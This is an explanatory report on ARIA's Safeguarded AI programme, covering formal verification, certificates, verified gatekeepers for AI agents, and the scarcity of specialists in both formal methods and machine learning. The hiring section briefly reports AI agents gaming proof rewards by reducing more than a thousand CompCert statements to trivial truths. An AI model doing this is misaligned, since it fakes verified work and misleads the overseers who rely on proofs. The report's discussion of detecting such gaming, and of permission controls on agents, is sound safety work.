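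He also chose application criteria that avoid the hardest modelling problems. Experts should broadly agree on how the system works and be able to measure it, and small initial differences should not make its behaviour unpredictable. A power grid has many parts, but engineers understand them. The human body, which appears in the critics' example about DNA, would be a poor choice. Some of Dalrymple's own candidates also fit these criteria poorly. In weather prediction, for example, small measurement errors grow quickly.

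### What the theorists work on

The theory teams' shared task is to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages in the table's first row. In August 2026, ARIA listed 22 theory projects, 15 of them active. The list does not sort the projects by discipline, but their titles suggest the following groups.

| Main subject | Projects | Still active |
|---|---|---|
| Category theory | 9 | 7 |
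| Probabilistic programs and systems | 5 | 3 |
| Machine learning and AI agents | 4 | 2 |
| Models of concurrent or complex systems | 3 | 3 |
| General foundations | 1 | 0 |

Eight of the titles concern probability or randomness, including three in the category theory group. Researchers at British universities lead 13 of the projects. The other leads include independent researchers, small organisations, and mathematicians and computer scientists at universities in Estonia and Italy.

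Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how things combine, whatever they are made of. It uses string diagrams, in which boxes stand for processes and wires carry the output of one box to another. Fabio Zanasi of University College London and Pawel Sobocinski of Tallinn University of Technology each led a project on string diagrams for probabilistic systems.

Two pumps are enough to illustrate why such diagrams need exact rules. Suppose a power supply fails with probability 1/100. In one diagram a single power-supply box feeds a wire that splits and runs to both pumps, so both stop with probability 1/100. In another, each pump has its own supply, and both stop with probability

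1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

Because the box is random, replacing one diagram with the other understates the risk of losing both pumps by a factor of 100. If the box involved no randomness, the two diagrams would mean the same thing and software could safely make the replacement. A theory of these diagrams has to state which replacements preserve the probabilities, so that a program or an AI agent can simplify a large model without changing its predictions.

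Other theorists work on certificates. Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham leads a project on supermartingales, which are quantities whose expected value never rises. Suppose the level in a water tank rises by 1 cm each minute with probability 1/3 and falls by 1 cm with probability 2/3. Give each level x the danger score V(x) = 2ˣ⁻¹⁰⁰, which is 1 at 100 cm and halves with every centimetre below that. The expected score one minute later is

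1/3 · V(x + 1) + 2/3 · V(x − 1) = 2/3 · V(x) + 1/3 · V(x) = V(x).

The expected score therefore never rises above its starting value. Since a full tank scores 1, the probability that the tank fills before it runs empty is at most the starting score. At 90 cm, this bound is 2⁻¹⁰, just under 0.001.

The formula for V is a certificate that anyone can check with one line of algebra. Finding a suitable V for a real system is much harder, so Ammann wants to train neural networks to act as certificates and then check them. This requires probability theory to state the right condition, machine learning to find the network, and verification to prove that the condition holds for every state.

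Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford leads SAINT, a project on the formal certification of AI agents in the world. He and Giacobbe previously worked together on neural networks that serve as Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities used to prove that a system settles down. Radu Calinescu's ULTIMATE project at the University of York combines probabilistic modelling and verification with synthesis, the automatic construction of a system from its requirements.

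### Databases, interfaces and voting rules

The infrastructure team's job is to store all this so that many AI agents can work on it at once. Ordinary version control compares lines of text, so it can miss conflicts. For example, one agent might change a tank's limit from 100 cm to 90 cm in one file while another uses the old value in a second file to prove that the level never exceeds the limit. The edits don't overlap, so a text-based tool would merge them. Ammann plans a database that checks proofs whenever someone changes the data, so it would reject the merge until somebody repaired the proof.

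The database should also let each agent work on its own copy and check many proofs in parallel. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem needed some of the same features. Building the database requires experience with distributed databases, compilers and proof assistants. Dalrymple had planned to hire one or two software organisations also strong in mathematics.

For the interaction work, Dalrymple wanted software organisations that were good at design. ARIA gives the example of AI assistants that help people write and review world models and specifications. Ammann emphasises audit tools that show reviewers counterexamples and hidden assumptions. This emphasis is sensible, given how often people in the capture-the-flag experiment approved faulty specifications.

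Reviewers also need to know whose wishes a specification should express. For example, households, hospitals and environmental groups might have to choose between specifications for a cheap, a reliable and a green power grid.

| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | Cheap | Reliable | Green |
| Hospitals | Reliable | Green | Cheap |
| Environmental groups | Green | Cheap | Reliable |

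Two of the three groups prefer cheap to reliable, two prefer reliable to green, and two prefer green to cheap. Whichever specification wins, a majority would prefer another. Specialists in social choice theory study such problems and can design procedures that do more than count votes, such as bargaining over how much each group gives up.

ARIA set aside £3.4 million for sociotechnical work and chose six teams. Its introduction to the teams lists backgrounds including economics, law, policy, the social sciences and practical philosophy. Ammann also wants regulators and customers to be able to confirm that a proof describes the system in front of them, which critics of guaranteed safe AI had said would be difficult. This work needs security engineers as well as lawyers. She points to cryptographic proofs that reveal no confidential details and to hardware that protects data while processing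 it.

### People who know the industry

For the first round of applications, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million and looked for product developers and end-users in safety-critical fields. It planned a second round of £8.4 million about a year later. Nine teams took part in the first round, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

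One of them, SAILS, studies pharmaceutical supply chains. Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, who run the start-up HASH, lead the team. According to ARIA's programme page, they interviewed more than 80 people in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. The interviews give an idea of how much work it takes to build a world model, because much of the information the model needs may be known only to the people who do the job.

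Thomas Morstyn, a power systems specialist at Oxford, leads another team, SAGEflex. Britain's future grid will have millions more electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, too many for a traditional central controller. The team is studying reinforcement learning, in which many devices learn to make local decisions that work well together. The university says grid operators have not adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees. The team's work includes writing safety specifications and a series of test problems, which requires people who know how a grid can fail.

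Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, also at Oxford, apply PRISM, a set of tools for verifying probabilistic models, to AI that runs business processes. Yoshida also led one of the theory projects.

### Why ARIA dropped machine learning

ARIA had intended to give £18 million, about 30 per cent of the budget, to a single non-profit organisation for machine learning. ARIA (2025) invited up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. Besides technical skill, Dalrymple required the winner to have "world-class" information security, the ability to attract leading researchers, and a diverse board that would decide what was safe to publish. ARIA expected the work to run from the beginning of 2026 until the end of the programme.

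Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to think it more likely than not that no team would win. Several successive AI models had exceeded his expectations, so he expected that many of the capabilities he wanted would appear without ARIA's help. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection at once, and ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling. It later also cancelled the second round of applications. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and in May 2026 published a new plan with only two areas, tooling and applications.

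Ammann gives two reasons for the change: general AI models are progressing fast, and countries now seem less likely to agree in time to use gatekeepers. Dalrymple had hoped that a successful demonstration would make such an agreement possible. In his simplified model of rival developers, cooperation became a rational choice if the safe route took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI. According to ARIA's programme page, Dalrymple's hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available had also proved false. A gatekeeper does not protect against people who use AI without one, so Ammann's plan now puts more emphasis on making society harder to attack.

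The first reason has good support for proof search. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals cites a 2025 benchmark in which general language models had to write verified programs for 12,504 formal specifications. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. The later results on Iris and Fermat's Last Theorem are even stronger.

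The claim that these capabilities would arrive by default has less support for the rest of the cancelled work, and Dalrymple expected only "many" of them to do so. The winning organisation would also have trained controllers that are easy to verify, and a general model that writes good proofs does not automatically provide such a controller. In the 2025 competition for neural network verifiers, even small networks often needed changes before the tools could handle them.

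The change also means that ARIA no longer needs an organisation that can retrain advanced models, though every new applications team must be good at directing existing ones. The theorists kept their contracts, but for now security engineers have become more central, and experts on power grids and medicine supplies less so.

### The cybersecurity call

ARIA opened the new applications call on 20 May 2026 with £20 million. It wanted three to six "blue teams" to build and verify security software, and one red team to attack the results. Each blue team would receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and the red team would receive £2 million to £3 million. An organisation could apply for both roles but hold only one.

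The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one, and the blue team spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing its next target. The red team can see the work throughout. It looks for attacks that the proof does not cover, including those that exploit an incomplete specification or a false assumption. In Philipp's security software, outside tests exposed faults of this kind after every proof had passed.

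Each blue team typically has two to four people, who between them need deep knowledge of security, systems engineering and formal methods. They must also rely on AI for work that would otherwise be impractical. ARIA expects an average of up to £200,000 per cycle for computing, which over seven cycles would come to £1.4 million, nearly half of a £3 million grant. Pure research tools do not qualify. ARIA also doesn't want a red team of penetration testers with no real interest in formal methods.

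ARIA's six example targets include software for secure connections and a verified proof checker. Two are directly about AI agents, and one of these is a path that every output of an AI system must pass through before it can have any effect. For the purchasing agent described earlier, a proof could show that no payment bypasses the approval check, but not that the check makes good decisions.

The other target is an environment where an agent can use only the permissions it holds and cannot forge new ones. An agent with permission to pay only invoice 17 cannot pay invoice 18 or read the company's email, even if someone tricks it. Neither target requires a proof about the neural network, so both avoid the scaling problem that limits compact proofs and network verifiers.

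Verified code offers little protection against cyberattacks that depend on phishing, other deception of people or compromised suppliers. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the total cost of cyberattacks.

The first deadline passed on 1 July, and projects were due to start on 1 September. On 18 November 2026 ARIA's funding page still listed the successful teams as due to be announced "in the coming months". The blue-team track had meanwhile reopened. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants, the next deadline was 31 October, with decisions due on 30 November. The original call had already provided for continued applications, so the reopening doesn't mean that too few good teams applied in the summer.

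### Whether the bet on category theory will pay off

The case for category theory begins with systems that no single kind of model describes well. In one of Dalrymple's examples, vaccine research changes the course of an epidemic, and a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. Different experts would normally model the research, the epidemic and the grid in different mathematical languages, which would make it hard to prove a claim about all three.

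Ammann wants a common language that all of these models can be translated into. People already draw electronic circuits, computer programs and many kinds of model as diagrams of connected parts, and category theory has general rules for combining such diagrams. She compares the most ambitious version to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind today's SQL databases.

The language also has to cover two kinds of uncertainty. Records can give the probability that a pump fails in a given month, but nobody can reliably assign probabilities to what an attacker will do next. A model that includes both must average over the possible failures and assume the worst about the attacker.

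A good method of combining models would also save proof work. Suppose one tank drains into another. An engineer proves that the second tank never overflows as long as at most 3 cm per second flows in, and that the first tank never releases more than that. Together the two proofs cover both tanks, so nobody has to analyse the pair as one large system. If the second tank also feeds the first, each proof may assume the other's conclusion, which could make the argument circular. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead theory projects, on using this kind of reasoning to combine Lyapunov functions.

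However, successful verifiers exploit the special structure of one kind of problem, which a general language may not capture. Alpha-beta-CROWN, for example, is fast because it bounds each ReLU with linear functions. Ammann acknowledges that the common language can describe neural networks as ordinary continuous functions, but only inefficiently unless it also records their internal structure. Translating from the common language into a specialised tool could also introduce mistakes. And Dalrymple wanted experts without mathematical training to use the system, so the interface would have to hide most of the category theory from people like those SAILS interviewed.

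The programme's own applications provide little evidence for or against the need for a new modelling language. Yoshida and Parker's project relies on PRISM, and the cybersecurity examples build on existing work such as seL4 and verified cryptography. If the blue teams succeed, their success will be evidence for AI-assisted verification but not necessarily for a new language. Engineers also need such a language least for software on its own, since they can already describe programs precisely.

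A better test would be a system that mixes software, physics and human decisions, such as a power grid or a supply chain. ARIA cancelled the funding round meant to build those systems, although it was considering extensions for a few existing teams. Unless one of those teams or a later project adopts the common language before the end of 2027, the programme could end without anyone learning whether the language helps.

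## People who know both formal methods and machine learning

Verifying some of the software that ARIA's cybersecurity teams have chosen requires knowledge of machine learning as well as formal methods. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project funded by the call that involves Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. Keystone deals with inference serving, the software that takes prompts from many users, runs them through a language model on shared graphics processors and returns the answers. The researchers want machine-checked guarantees that an attacker can't stop the service for everyone and that the server keeps customers apart when their prompts share a processor.

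### A specification that takes both skills

A formal-methods specialist would probably start on the second failure with a property called noninterference. Let a be one customer's prompt and b everyone else's. The reply to the first customer should not depend on b:

reply(a, b) = reply(a, b′) for all a, b and b′.

Many real servers violate this formula without leaking anything, even though it seems to express what the customer wants. Servers process prompts in batches to save time, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the processor adds rounded numbers, which can change the totals slightly. If two possible next words are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and then the rest of the reply changes too. The reply therefore depends on how busy the server is. Someone who has run language models may already know this and avoid spending weeks on a proof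 that cannot succeed.

The engineers could repair the specification in at least two ways. They could make the processor add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which usually slows the server. Or they could prove a different property, that the server never reads memory belonging to another customer's prompt.

The choice affects whether a server can reuse work across customers. Many prompts begin with the same long instructions, so a server can save time by processing them once and reusing the result. If it does this across customers, the second customer can tell from the faster reply that somebody else recently sent the same text. The noninterference formula allows this because it covers only the content of the reply, not its timing. The memory rule forbids it, but the time saved is lost. To choose between them, a team has to know how useful the reuse is, what an attacker could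 learn from it and what each formula permits.

Policy researchers have also become interested in this kind of software. In June 2026, the research organisation RAND studied whether formal methods could meaningfully secure AI infrastructure, according to a one-sentence summary in Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August, proposes data centres designed to protect trained models from the most capable governments. The design divides the computers into separate zones, uses hardware that lets data flow only one way, and relies on formally verified protocols for communication between zones. It also keeps features to a minimum, as seL4's engineers did.

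*Provable Security* (2026), a talk by Forrest Shull of the US defence department, lists workforce gaps in government and industry among the barriers to wider use of formal methods.

### What the available numbers measure

Statements that these specialists are scarce are much easier to find than estimates of how many there are. For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, the best-known survey of that field, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol asked 130 prominent experts, including three Turing Award winners, 30 questions about research, industry and education. The survey records these experts' views but doesn't estimate how many people work in the field. Prominent researchers may also see less of industry's hiring problems than employers do.

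Two other figures give a rough idea of how many people know both fields. Seven tools appeared in the main ranking of the 2025 competition for neural network verifiers, and four of ARIA's 22 theory projects were mainly about machine learning or AI agents. But a tool can have one developer or twenty, and ARIA's list reflects what it chose to fund. Counting Lean users would overstate the number, since most of Buzzard's volunteers, for example, never needed to know how a neural network works.

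A better estimate could come from comparing two lists of people with both skills, such as the developers of neural network verifiers and the authors of papers that prove theorems about trained models. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the first list has 60 names, the second has 50, and 15 people are on both. The first list then contains 30 per cent of the people on the second. If it contains the same share of everyone with both skills, there are

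60 / 0.30 = 200

such people. Ecologists count fish this way. The estimate would probably be too low, because someone who appears on one list is more likely than average to appear on the other. It would also leave out people whose employers do not let them publish.

Any count of people who know both fields depends on how much skill in each it requires. Someone who can export a network and run alpha-beta-CROWN has some of both skills, but may not be able to tell why a bound is loose. Presumably far fewer people could lead a project like compact proofs.

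### How Gross and Barrett came to combine the fields

Jason Gross and Clark Barrett both learned formal methods before machine learning. Gross's doctorate at MIT, which he finished in 2021, was about making Rocq proofs fast enough for large programs. In 2024 he and his colleagues published the work on compact proofs. Part of the problem was familiar from his doctorate, since a compact proof also has to limit how much computation a check needs. He then led lf-lean at Theorem Labs, which required him to know Rocq in detail and to get useful work out of AI agents.

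Barrett's 2003 Stanford doctorate was on methods used in SMT solvers. In 2017 he was one of the five researchers behind Reluplex, the verifier from which Marabou developed. SMT solvers already split problems into linear cases, as Marabou does with each ReLU, so Barrett's experience applied almost directly to neural networks. He is now co-chief executive of &Truth, a Palo Alto start-up he co-founded to verify software with AI.

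Barrett's 14 years do not show how long the combination takes to learn, because he could hardly have specialised in verifying neural networks in 2003, when few needed it. The three years between Gross's doctorate and his paper are a better guide, but he was already an expert in proof, and his co-authors included experienced interpretability researchers. Both men also began with networks far smaller than a language model. Because both succeeded, their careers are little evidence of how long an average person would take or how many give up.

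Students can now learn both subjects from the start. *Provably reliable machine learning systems* (Shubham Ugare, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, lists machine learning and formal methods as its two keywords. American doctorates in computer science usually take five or six years, so a university that expanded such training today would produce few graduates before 2031. Someone who already has one of the skills should need less time to learn the other, particularly for a narrow task.

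Work at Stanford gives an idea of what that narrow task might be. Researchers in a project described by Stanford train a controller for an autonomous vehicle together with a neural certificate of its safety, and use Marabou to find where the certificate fails. A controller with one number as its state is enough to show the loop. The state x should move towards 0, so the engineers require

|x + u(x)| < |x| whenever 0.05 ≤ |x| ≤ 1,

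where u(x) is the controller's correction. Suppose they train it on the states −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and it learns to do nothing when |x| is below 0.2 and otherwise to remove half of the excess over 0.2. At x = 0.5 it moves the state to 0.35, and at x = 1 to 0.6. The two negative states work the same way, so all four training examples pass. A verifier would then return a counterexample such as x = 0.1, where the correction is 0 and the state never moves.

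The engineers add 0.1 to the training data, train again and repeat the check. If counterexamples keep appearing, the remedy could be more training, a larger network, a different certificate or a weaker requirement. A machine learning researcher tends to think of the first two and a formal-methods researcher of the last two, so someone who can consider all four will waste less time.

A team can also spread the knowledge over several people. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) names four communities whose ideas AI safety needs: human–AI interaction researchers, who study which guarantees people want; machine learning theorists; developers of foundation models, which include today's language models; and formal-methods researchers. Nobody is likely to master all four. The compact proofs team divided its work in a similar way, but Chan's part included turning informal claims about the network into theorem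 statements. Without someone who can do that, a team may produce a good explanation and a valid proof that are about slightly different things.

### Who wants to hire them

Much of the new commercial demand comes from software security. Cade Metz reported in the New York Times in autumn 2026 that &Truth, the start-ups Axiom and Logical Intelligence, and the AI laboratories Anthropic and OpenAI hope to use Lean to verify the world's software. They want to train AI systems that do in hours or days what takes experts years. Training such a system requires machine learning, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many proofs and learns from those that Lean accepts. It also requires people who can tell when the model is earning its reward by proving trivial theorems, as the agents did when they reduced more than a thousand of CompCert's statements to `True`.

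These companies compete with older employers for some of the same people. Chip makers have employed formal-methods specialists since at least the 1990s, when a division error in Intel's Pentium processor cost the company $475 million. Amazon's cloud business hired Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, in 2023. Both kinds of employer can hire people who might otherwise have worked on AI safety, even if the employer has no interest in the subject.

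Public programmes also offer large sums. A team with a £3 million ARIA grant might spend £1.4 million on computing, leaving £1.6 million for two to four people over about 13 months, or £400,000 to £800,000 per person. That money has to cover overheads and other costs as well as salaries, but a university or start-up could use it to make a competitive offer.

Career advice has been more cautious. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact work, rates formal verification as "Sometimes recommended — under-researched" in its career review. It based the review on interviews with several people and at least half a day of reading. It also describes proof assistants as not well developed, which is hard to reconcile with the proofs of 2026.

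### Whether AI will remove the shortage

Evan Miyazono (2025), in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, accepted that qualified specialists were scarce but argued that automation could soon fill the gap. His organisation, Atlas Computing, similarly argued in *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* that AI could bring verification into widespread use in years instead of decades.

He has largely been right about proofs. The results on Iris and Fermat's Last Theorem support him, as does a more recent example. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person with ordinary consumer subscriptions to AI models built and verified every layer from an application down to a chip, up to the point of sending the design for manufacture, in five weeks. Expert teams spent years on earlier verified stacks. The comparison is not exact, because the strength of the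 verification varies between layers, but the difference in labour is still enormous.

However, that one person was a formal-methods specialist, and the paper does not claim that others could do the same. Experts also supervised the SPARK project and the translation of CompCert. These projects show that AI lets a specialist do far more, but they are weak evidence that a company could manage without one. Ending the shortage in Miyazono's sense would require that.

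The verification company Galois expects work in the field to change rather than disappear. Its *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* compares the field to a guild whose members wrote proofs that few outsiders could understand. It argues that AI will make proofs abundant and that people must now build the infrastructure that lets one verified system rely on another. Galois sells this kind of expertise, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

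A project by Galois and the AI company Math, Inc., conceived and funded by RAND, will at least produce some evidence. Galois' *High Voltage* describes the task, which is to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel that handle the opening exchange of WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections. The team wants to prove that the code follows the protocol and makes no memory errors, and to do so faster than people could by hand. This will be a good test of proof on code already in use, but a weaker test of writing specifications, because WireGuard's designers have already decided what the protocol should do.

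Whether employers end up needing more specialists or fewer depends on two quantities:

specialist work = number of projects × specialist time per project.

If AI had done all 11 person-years of proof for seL4, only the two person-years of design and programming would have remained. On those figures, total demand for specialists would fall unless there were at least 6.5 times as many projects. In Philipp's comparison, agents cut the work by a factor of 20, including review, so keeping demand level would take 20 times as many projects. Both ratios come from single cases, and the first counts ordinary programming as specialist work.

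Verified systems are so rare that even a twentyfold increase would leave most software unverified. A lack of organisations that want verified software is more likely to limit growth than a lack of software to verify. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that AI will lower the cost of specifications and proofs, but that organisational inertia and the difficulty of large projects will last for some time. It suggests investing in a risky attempt to make verification work on projects of more than a million lines, and in verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with a definite plan for getting people to adopt the verified versions. If adoption stays slow, AI could reduce the demand for specialists by making the existing ones more productive.

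The equation does not apply to people who maintain proof checkers, because one good kernel can serve any number of projects. The world may need only a few dozen maintainers, however much verification grows. But every project that uses AI-written proofs depends on their work, and the bugs of July 2026 showed how quickly they may have to respond. Higher demand for verified software will not necessarily create jobs for them, since the companies that benefit from a free checker don't have to pay for it.

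AI provers also do less to relieve the shortage when the theorem is about a trained network. The compact proofs were held back because nobody could explain why the errors in a network mostly cancel. Even a system that can prove any true inequality has to be given one that is true and worth proving. AI may learn to supply such explanations, but its success at proving theorems about compilers and prime numbers is poor evidence that it will.

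An experiment could test the disagreement. Researchers could give specialists and ordinary software engineers the same AI agents and the same plain-English requirement, such as keeping customers apart on a shared server. A separate team would then attack the verified programs and count the failures that the specifications had allowed. If the engineers' programs had no more of these failures than the specialists', Miyazono's prediction would look right for specifications as well as proofs.
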